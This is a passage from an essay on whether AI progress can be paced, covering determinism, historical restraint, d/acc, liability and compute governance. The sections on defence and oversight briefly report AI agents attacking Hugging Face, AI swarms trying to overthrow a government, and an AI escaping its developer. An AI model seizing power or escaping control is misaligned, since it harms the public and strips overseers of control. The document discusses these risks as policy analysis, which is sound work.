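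Rao (2026) argued for pacing on accelerationist grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, with the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone can want more technology without wanting it as fast as possible. A person who wants as much progress as possible over thirty years could reasonably accept a slower 2027 if the alternative was a disaster that turned the public against AI.

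The two sides may also have meant different things by "fast". *The Pacing of the Frontier* suggests that many opponents of the statement expected steady improvement and did not want to lose it, while many signatories expected AI research to automate itself and progress to explode. Ball, who signed, wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. This account comes from a supporter of the statement and may be biased in its favor, but it fits what the signatories asked for. *The Pacing of the Frontier* also notes that OpenAI was deliberately slowing its development after the Hugging Face attack, so at least one leading company could slow down for a while when it wanted to.

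### Mechanize's argument from history

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job, make a better case for inevitability, without appealing to the will of the universe. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their view is a nearly pure form of technological determinism, in which humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses.

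They begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, several people often take the next step independently:

- In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same process for smelting aluminium.
- In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other.
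- On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day.

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. They see the same pattern in AI. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that the compute for a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

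Their next argument concerns societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies sooner or later find it.

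Finally, they argue that the incentives to develop a useful technology outweigh efforts to restrain it. They accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but point out that coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States failed to restrict encryption. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so any country that refused it would soon fall behind. They also expect AI systems that replace workers to outcompete tools that help them. For example, a vacuum cleaner needs a person to operate it, but a manufacturer could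 build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without operators.

Barnett and colleagues end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That gives them an interest in persuading talented people that somebody else would do the work anyway, but it doesn't make their account of history wrong.

Some of that history is selective, though. The monarchs were mostly trying to control what printers published, and they let printing itself spread. China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, even though anyone who learned it could have profited enormously. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge in their summary that "delaying or regulating" a powerful technology may be possible. They deny only that humanity can forgo it altogether, which is a much weaker claim than that the future is already written.

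### Unused wheels and missing incentives

Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, named his reply *Technocalvinism* after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that the recipe for the Romans' excellent concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. The Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer, and nothing like it appeared again until at least the fourteenth century. He adds that large parts of the world had no states until outsiders brought them.

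These cases count against the claim that everyone invents the same things in the same order. Drago's llama example is weaker. He argues that the Incas could have hitched llamas to carts, but Inca roads climbed mountains by flights of steps, where pack animals are more useful than carts. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the Aztecs had no rival with carts until the Spanish arrived. A society may leave an invention unused for centuries if it faces no competitive pressure, but AI companies face a great deal of it.

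Drago thinks this sort of answer makes the theory unfalsifiable, because the determinist can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it early and too small if they leave it alone. The complaint is fair unless the determinist can say which technologies are decisive before seeing what happened to them. Barnett and colleagues offer a test, a "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantage with no good substitute, but they give no way to measure it.

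Drago's better example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power long cost more than coal, but governments subsidised them and they now compete on price. He makes the same point about AI, since OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. In both cases people sped up a technology by paying for it before the market would. But speeding up a substitute is easier than forbidding something profitable, so renewable energy is weak evidence that anyone could hold AI back.

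Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives more evidence that technologies can be held back. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development sometimes stalled even without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould did to bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than most people suppose. The same cases also show how harmful delay can be, which is Andreessen's point about invisible deaths.

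Incentives also depend on what people believe about the danger. Grace sets out a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them ten units. If there is no disaster, a developer who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected results for one developer are:

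| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other developer does, as Mechanize's founders would expect. If *p* is above 90%, building is never the better choice. Between those values, each developer does best by doing what the other does. Grace says the numbers are invented, and a real catastrophe would cost far more than ten times the price of building. If a catastrophe cost 1,000 units, building alone would be the better choice only if *p* were below about 0.9%. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because a developer who expects the other to build faces the catastrophe either way. So for a very wide range of risks, each developer's best choice depends on whether it can trust the other to hold back.

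Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who studies how people might gradually lose power to AI, makes a related objection, arguing that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent even though the way large groups make decisions can change. A civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. He sees a race between the people building tools for coordination and the people trying to make human labour worthless. His argument gives reason to think that past failures of restraint do not set a fixed limit, but better coordination may not arrive in time, and the July signatories said that the tools for it do not yet exist.

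### Eventually, or on this date and in this form

"AI progress is inevitable" can mean that someone will build very powerful AI eventually. It can also mean that someone will build it by about 2030, or that it will take a particular form, such as agents that replace workers instead of tools that help them. Evidence for the first claim may do little to settle the other two.

Gray and Bell invented the telephone at about the same time, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. Likewise, one engineer who refuses to work at Mechanize will probably change very little. But a law that bound both Bell and Gray could have delayed them both, and a shortage of copper wire would have delayed everyone. The more an invention depends on earlier ones, the more ways there are to slow it down. GPT-4 appeared within about two years of the compute it needed becoming available, so whoever controls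 the supply of compute has some control over when such models arrive.

Grace observes that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that misses some dangerous projects as worthless. But a five-year delay could give researchers time to find out how to make a system safe, or voters time to decide what they want from it. Andreessen would point out that it would also postpone the benefits by five years.

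*Water Above the Ocean* takes the determinist view that how a society produces things largely determines what kind of society it is, but still rejects Mechanize's conclusion. It argues that an inevitable outcome can be delayed for a very long time, just as water that will eventually run downhill can stay frozen in a glacier. How the outcome comes about also matters enormously. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author does not want the United States to stop AI unilaterally, and expects delays to self-driving cars to lead to deaths, but asks people who speed things up to defend that choice rather than pretend they have none.

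Rules can more easily change what form a technology takes than whether it exists. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technology "bends toward money" and that regulation changes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. On this view, incentives are as powerful as Mechanize's founders think, but governments help set them.

### Five attempts at restraint

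No federal law banned nuclear power in the United States, though some states barred new plants, including California from 1976 and Minnesota from 1994. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in the 1970s, added safety requirements that made reactors slower and more expensive to build. High interest rates and weak growth in demand for electricity also discouraged utilities from building them. Between 1978 and 2013, no one began building a reactor that went on to produce power. The first of the new reactors, in Georgia, started up in 2023. It and its twin cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. In 1973, officials had expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000. They supplied about a fifth, and polluting coal and gas plants filled much of the gap. France meanwhile built dozens of reactors, so the restraint was not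 worldwide.

Human cloning has stayed off limits almost everywhere since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries ban it. The United States has no federal ban, though some states do, and the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration from 2005. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues respond that no country gains a quick advantage from cloning people, because a clone takes decades to grow up. That delay certainly makes cloning less tempting. Countries also seem to give up little by banning it, because cloning is unreliable (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts) and the bans mostly still allow related stem cell research.

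Scientists did restrain themselves over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that might create dangerous bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with precautions matched to the risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the laboratories it funded, and it began relaxing them about three years later as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The restrictions delayed some research by months and required several years of expensive containment. American regulators approved insulin made by bacteria in 1982, so the pause evidently didn't cripple the industry.

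Efforts to restrain nuclear weapons, Mechanize's main example of failed restraint, have worked better than Mechanize suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do, although many more could build one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly all other states have promised not to, and international inspectors check their nuclear plants. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The 1963 test ban, which The New Indian Express discusses, covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have involved decades of inspections and sanctions, and a war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. They never stopped the original nuclear powers from building tens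 of thousands of warheads.

Encryption is the clearest failure of government control. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the 1990s it generally allowed mass-market software abroad only with 40-bit keys. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about a week. Programmers outside the United States wrote their own strong encryption, and activists exported American code by printing it in books. Barnett and colleagues write that the effort collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in back door for the government, but the export limits lasted until 2000. They also mention the prosecution of developers, but the best-known target, Phil Zimmermann, was investigated for three years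 and never charged. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which attackers could exploit.

| | Visibility of inputs | Number of actors | Commercial value | Agreement on the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear power** | High: large plants | A few dozen utilities | High, but with substitutes | Divided | 35 years in which nobody began a reactor that went on to produce power |
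| **Human cloning** | Low: an ordinary laboratory | Many capable laboratories | Low | Very wide | No known case in nearly 30 years |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Low, but much of the money was public | A small group of laboratories | Uncertain then, high later | Wide agreement that the risk was unknown | A pause of months, then years of rules |
| **Nuclear weapons** | High: fuel plants and tests | States only | Little; huge military value | Wide, though nuclear states kept theirs | Nine nuclear states |
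| **Encryption** | Almost none: code | Anyone with a computer | High and rising | Very little | Failure by 2000 |
| **Frontier AI** | High for data centres, low for what they do | A few developers, many users | Extremely high | Divided | Undecided |

Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and each measure is a rough judgement, but visible inputs do not seem essential to restraint, since cloning needs no large plant and restraint on it has held. Agreement about the harm looks more important. Efforts to restrict encryption faced almost every obstacle at once: nobody could see the inputs, anyone could join in, companies wanted to sell it, and many people thought the restriction was more harmful than the technology.

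Frontier AI is easier to detect than encryption because training still takes large data centres. But The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data centre training the next model looks just like one answering questions about recipes. Governments may therefore find it easier to limit the size of data centres than the speed at which models improve, much as the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered only the tests that other countries could detect.

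AI falls between nuclear weapons and encryption in the number of actors involved. Sacks counts two companies at the frontier, fewer than the number of nuclear-armed states. But once someone publishes a model's weights, copying them is as easy as copying encryption software. *A question for everyone who is saying that #AI must be regulated* recalls how open-source programmers "blew straight past" the cryptography rules of the 1990s and predicts the same for AI, which it expects people to run at home. It therefore favors regulating what people do with AI and leaving the code alone. The comparison with encryption works better for existing models than for the next frontier model, which somebody still has to pay to train.

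AI looks hardest to restrain when we consider its commercial value. According to Karpf, Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. None of the five technologies was expected to be worth anything like that when people were deciding whether to restrain it. Mechanize's founders are right that we can learn little from cloning and nuclear power about resisting such a temptation. But under a limit on new frontier models, customers would keep all the models they already have, which are a partial substitute for new ones, as coal was for uranium. The loss would be the difference in value between the next model and the current one, which may be very large but is less than the value of AI as a whole.

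People disagree about the harm from AI more than they did about cloning. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies fear that AI could develop faster than anyone can understand or control, while the President called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's proposal. The scientists at Asilomar also lacked a consensus that recombinant DNA was dangerous, but they agreed that they did not know. There were only about 140 of them, and few had investors to answer to.

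## The case for many separate safeguards instead of one controller

Some people who doubt that anyone could gain central control of AI, or who strongly oppose it, still want protection from the technology's harms. They favor many separate safeguards, with software makers, hospitals, DNA suppliers and courts each guarding against the harms nearest to them. If the safeguards work, a society can live with a dangerous capability without anyone deciding who may have it.

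### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this idea d/acc, a play on e/acc. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, spells it out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that some technologies should go faster than others. He would speed up those that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, provided they don't hand more power to a central authority. They fall into four groups:

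- **Biological defence** includes air filters, tests of wastewater for new viruses, and vaccines with openly published instructions.
- **Physical defence** includes solar panels and batteries, which make communities less dependent on a central grid.
- **Cyber defence** includes formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine.
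- **Information defence** includes prediction markets and Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings filter their air and 60% of people respond to alerts from a pocket tester by wearing masks or staying at home. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others. That number falls to 1.8 if filters cut transmission by 40%, or to 1.5 if masks and staying at home halve it. The epidemic keeps growing with either measure alone, but with both the number falls to 0.9 and the epidemic dies out. Several mediocre defences can therefore stop an epidemic that none of them could stop alone, and no one has to find the person who released the virus.

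He distrusts a single controller because "the center is often itself the source of risk", and he gives Covid as an example. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which he thinks may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a lasting political backlash. The laboratory origin remains unproven, and governments also helped defend against the virus by paying for vaccines before anyone knew they would work. His argument about militaries is harder to answer. He thinks they are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments normally exempt them from safety rules.

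If defence and liability law proved too weak, Buterin would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that let them run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every such chip or for none, so nobody could exempt an army.

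This is a form of central control, since three bodies acting together would decide how fast AI could go. But it gives them no power to favour one developer over another, which removes much of what Buterin fears. Because all three must sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by mistake or as blackmail. If each body had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing to sign in a given week, the chance of a wrongful shutdown within a year would be about 79%. Requiring only two signatures would cut that to about 1.5%, but a single worried body could then no longer shut down industrial AI on its own.

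Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. The pause is meant to give people time to develop defences.

Buterin's view of when to slow AI has changed. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (Stocktwits, 2025) reports that in December 2025, after Senator Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Buterin replied that it was better to build a "pause button" than to slow AI straight away. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that by 8 November 2026 he thought slower growth in compute was "quite net good". He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two, and that the world needs the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. He added that delaying AI by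 a year would delay science by much less than a year, because research also depends on many other things. If so, Andreessen overestimates the lives lost to delay, although Buterin gives no figure for how much.

### Preventing the spread of a capability, or withstanding it

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position without sharing Buterin's worry about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast two policies. Non-proliferation tries to limit how many people can get a powerful capability, through export controls, licences or bans on open weights. Resilience is a society's ability to take a shock and keep working, which requires preparing in advance to limit the damage.

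Supporters of separate safeguards think safeguards inside a model are bound to be weak because harm depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a criminal trying to steal a company's passwords might use AI to collect employees' public posts, choose a target and write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent by itself, and only the criminal's program connects them. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to honest marketers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also work against criminals who write their own emails.

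Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals can ignore a licence requirement, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. To keep the policy working, a government would have to make it harsher every few years.

They also argue that letting only a few companies build models would make society more fragile, because thousands of products would depend on the same models and a single flaw would expose them all. Something like this happened in the 2000s, when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study safety. And a society that had relied on keeping a model secret would have few other defences if someone stole the model's weights.

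They still support some regulation, and praise how American regulators handled self-driving cars. Several agencies gathered evidence and set standards, and companies always risked losing their licences. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. The authorities controlled one use of AI, on public roads where everyone could see the crashes, and did not have to decide who could train a model.

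Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures could backfire. Early-warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help whatever AI turns out to be. Encouraging open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would still cautiously encourage open models for now, and be ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They keep their main conclusion but concede more than before. In 2025 they expected automated bug-hunting to favour defenders. They now say AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. They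 also accept that restricting access to the best models might help in the short run, but they think it would gain a few months at most because open models are only months behind.

Their best evidence that society can absorb such tools is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unexpected inputs into software to see what breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than any human can, and anyone can download one. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But a fuzzer usually finds only a crash, which a person must then turn into an attack, while Claude Mythos Preview completed whole simulated attacks by itself. Attackers have probably gained more from that ability than they did from fuzzers.

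### Ross and the complex system

In a July 2026 essay, the former British diplomat Carne Ross says he thinks AI is too complex a system for even a well-designed regulator to manage. He describes an enormous number of agents that act for themselves and constantly react to each other, so the whole system can suddenly tip from one state into another. He concludes that any stability has to come from how the agents behave.

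Ross applies this to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wants a new American body, modelled on financial regulators, to test frontier models before release, at first voluntarily and later by law. Ross replies that financial regulators failed to anticipate the instruments that helped cause the 2008 crash, and that new AI models are more numerous and more complicated. He adds that AI should be even harder to regulate than finance because AI is complex, while finance is only complicated.

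That last distinction is doubtful. Traders react to each other all the time, and the crash of 2008 closely resembles the sudden tipping he describes. If finance is a complex system, it is also evidence that rules can steady such a system without anyone predicting its behaviour. Deposit insurance, for instance, is a central rule that works by changing what each saver does. Since the 1930s it has made runs on American banks much rarer, because savers who know they will get their money back have less reason to panic.

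Ross would "immunise" society instead of regulating AI. Communities would govern themselves in small, connected groups, people everywhere would learn to recognise and resist harm from AI, and defensive AI would be part of ordinary life. He says this is only a hypothesis and he is not an AI expert. The medical comparison suggests a larger role for central bodies than he wants. Millions of individual people were immune to smallpox, but the disease disappeared because the World Health Organization coordinated a campaign that tracked outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them.

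### Liability without a licence

Courts can discourage harm without requiring developers to get permission first. If a developer injures someone, the victim can sue, and a court can order the developer to pay damages.

In many cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than it reasonably should have. One formula from American law treats a developer as negligent if it skipped a precaution even though:

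cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Under a negligence rule, a developer is negligent if it skips a $1 million test that would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage, because the test would have prevented $5 million in damage on average. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage however careful it was. Both rules give the developer a reason to look for cheap precautions. Hayek's followers tend to like liability because the developer probably knows more about those precautions than any official does.

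Untraceable harm and damage too large to pay for both weaken this incentive, and a formula shows by how much. The amount a developer should expect to pay is roughly:

probability of the harm × chance of proof × (damage or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and victims would have an even chance of proving the link. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $10 million. It would save money by refusing an $11 million precaution that removed the danger. Courts could double the damages to make up for the cases that victims cannot prove, but they cannot take more than the company has.

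A legislature could require developers to carry large amounts of insurance, as the United States does with nuclear plants. A company that could not find an insurer could not operate, so insurers would become something like licensing agencies, although there would be several of them. But insurers can run out of money too, and after a catastrophe that killed most people, no court would be left to award damages.

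Buterin prefers to hold users responsible first, because they decide what the AI does. Users may be poor or anonymous, so he would also hold developers responsible, along with deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service. Most unusually, he suggests making equipment owners pay if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give millions of owners a reason to secure their machines. An unsecured computer can endanger other people much as a car with bad brakes does, which is a reason to charge its owner even though it seems harsh to charge the victim of a break-in.

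Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that liability and threats of retaliation work among agents of similar power. Companies and customers fit that description fairly well, but an AI system that had escaped its developer and could defy the police would not, nor would a state that refused to let anyone sue its army.

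### Power in a few hands

Buterin worries about who would hold central control. In 2023, according to Unchained, he criticized plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they would use it well. His latest statement, an essay dated 28 November 2026, applies this criticism to AI companies that present themselves as careful.

The essay answers the blogger Scott Alexander. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore wants to keep a Plan C available, in which companies that take safety seriously would race ahead of the others, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. Alexander opposes telling companies and their employees to "stop unilaterally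 and raise awareness" (SURA), because the careful ones might leave and the race would continue without them.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies with an idea he learned from Alexander, that reasoned debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Most companies and countries think well of themselves, so most could justify a plan to race ahead by saying "we are the good guys". Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

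If several groups followed Plan C at once, they would race each other, and each might see the others' speed as a threat. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects such a race to reward secrecy and lead each group to trust fewer people. He also notes that the leading companies' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and contain nothing that other countries could enforce. This is partly why he sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish open weights.

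He suggests dividing a powerful model's weights physically among several jurisdictions. The computer needs all the weights to produce an answer, so presumably no jurisdiction could run the model without the others. As in his plan for chips, each holder could stop the system but none could use it alone.

Alexander reasonably answers that if the careful companies stop and the careless ones don't, power still ends up in a few hands, and probably worse ones. Buterin's principle shows what would happen if everyone behaved well, but it helps less against a rival who won't. Leaving AI to the market may not keep power dispersed either. Ross himself expects the winner to take nearly all of it, and the first company to reach human-level AI to dominate the world economy.

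Unlike a private company in the lead, a public authority would answer to voters or treaties, but it might keep its powers after the danger had passed. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask anyone who wants emergency restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open weights or prevent researchers from moving abroad.

### When defence comes too late

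A defender has to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Buterin reviewed the tools a hostile superintelligence might use to kill people, such as engineered diseases and hacking, and argued that each was far from certain to work. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than those people had listed. Defences against known attacks may do little against an unknown one. But the objection depends on the AI being much cleverer than its opponents, and it applies equally to a regulator with a list of forbidden capabilities.

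Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, worries that there may not be enough time. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he estimates that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about even. This is a personal judgement, and other experts would put the chance far lower. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He says the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or try to seize power more widely. He would probably slow AI development now, until security and government have caught up. By November 2026 Buterin wanted something similar, so the two disagree more about who should be in charge than about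 timing.

Defensive technology also has to compete for money and talent. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc depends on builders choosing defensive projects and on a culture that admires them for it, even though culture usually follows incentives. Buterin partly agrees and admits that avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. He has helped design systems that fund public goods without letting one official choose the recipients.

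### Patching 400 hospitals

Hospitals, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the places with weak defences, show what resilience requires in practice. In March 2017 Microsoft released a free update for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a program called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England. WannaCry relied on a hacking tool that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency. Buterin could fairly say that the centre was the source of the risk, but many hospitals had also not installed the update.

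Now suppose that a frontier model, which only a few trusted testers can use, finds a flaw in software that 400 hospitals use to store scans. (The figures are invented.) The maker needs 30 days to write a fix. After that, half of the remaining hospitals install it every 20 days. On day 90 someone publishes an open model that can find the same flaw, and criminals start using it. The number of hospitals still exposed on that day is:

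hospitals exposed = *N* × 2^(−(*T* − *M*) ÷ *H*)

Here *N* is the number of hospitals, *T* is the day attackers get the capability, *M* is the day the fix is ready, and *H* is the time it takes half of the remaining hospitals to install it. With these figures, 50 hospitals are exposed. If public money pays for more technicians and *H* falls to 10 days, only about six hospitals are exposed. Keeping the capability from criminals for another 60 days has the same effect. Doing both leaves almost no hospitals exposed. But if criminals get the capability before the fix is ready, all 400 hospitals are exposed, however good their technicians are.

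Restricting access and building resilience therefore complement each other. Restricting access creates a delay, which helps only if people use it to patch their systems, and patching achieves much more when they have that time. The formula is too optimistic in one way, because some hospital machines run software that nobody maintains any more and will never get a fix.

A capable model would also find more than one flaw. If it found ten, and each had a one in eight chance of still being open at a particular hospital, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one was open. (This assumes the flaws are independent, but a badly run hospital would probably have most of them open and a well-run one hardly any.) Patching quickly is risky too, because an update that crashes a hospital's system can harm patients without any attacker. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reports that outages were increasing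 in November 2026 and that organisations blamed some of them on hurried patches, although he seems to suspect that some were cyberattacks.

Most of these steps require public authority. A hospital that pays for technicians also protects nearby hospitals, which would have to take its patients if it closed. Because others share the benefit, it will probably spend less than would be best for everyone. Buterin's rule for owners of hijacked machines would push a rich hospital to patch faster, but it might just bankrupt a poor one. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to plan for finding and fixing flaws, but older machines stay in use for many years.

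Other defences have the same problem. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences achieves little if customers can go to a competitor that doesn't screen. New encryption works only if the computers at both ends of a connection support it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight large companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Thousands of separate organisations would have to make that change.

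Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires more of government than non-proliferation does. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to get warnings quickly to the people who could act on them. They doubt that the federal government is currently good at any of this. A president who cannot get technicians into 400 hospitals may still be able to order a handful of companies to hold back a model. Restricting those companies can therefore look easier, even to someone who thinks it is the worse policy.

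## The case for strong oversight of a few firms and data centres

Advocates of strong oversight argue that the most capable models come from training runs that few organisations can afford and that are hard to hide. If so, a regulator could learn a great deal about frontier AI by watching a small number of companies and data centres. Most advocates concede that no authority could keep track of every small model, but they don't think it needs to.

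### Why compute is easier to govern than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone with a copy can make another, and laws against copying work badly across borders. Compute comes from physical machines, and a machine busy with one job can't do another.

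Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of an AI supercomputer. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would need about 25 megawatts before cooling. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average, and could power up to 740,000 H100s.

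A company can hardly build such a site in secret, although Sastry and colleagues admit that someone might hide a smaller one underground or inside a factory. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the available methods. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the data centre's operator was cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

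Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Governments can also stop a chip from reaching a buyer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, but none had shipped. American officials never had that kind of control over encryption software, which people could print in a book. But the chip controls have had large gaps. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, and Commerce did not issue a rule against this until 16 November.

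Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure how fast each one works, whereas they have no good way to measure the talent of a research team. The training that a cluster can do is:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each sustains × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in about 145 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the longer run would cost nearly $140 million, so a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP exempts almost every university and start-up. For the biggest companies, that threshold is already low, since 740,000 such chips would reach it in about four days if the work divided perfectly between them.

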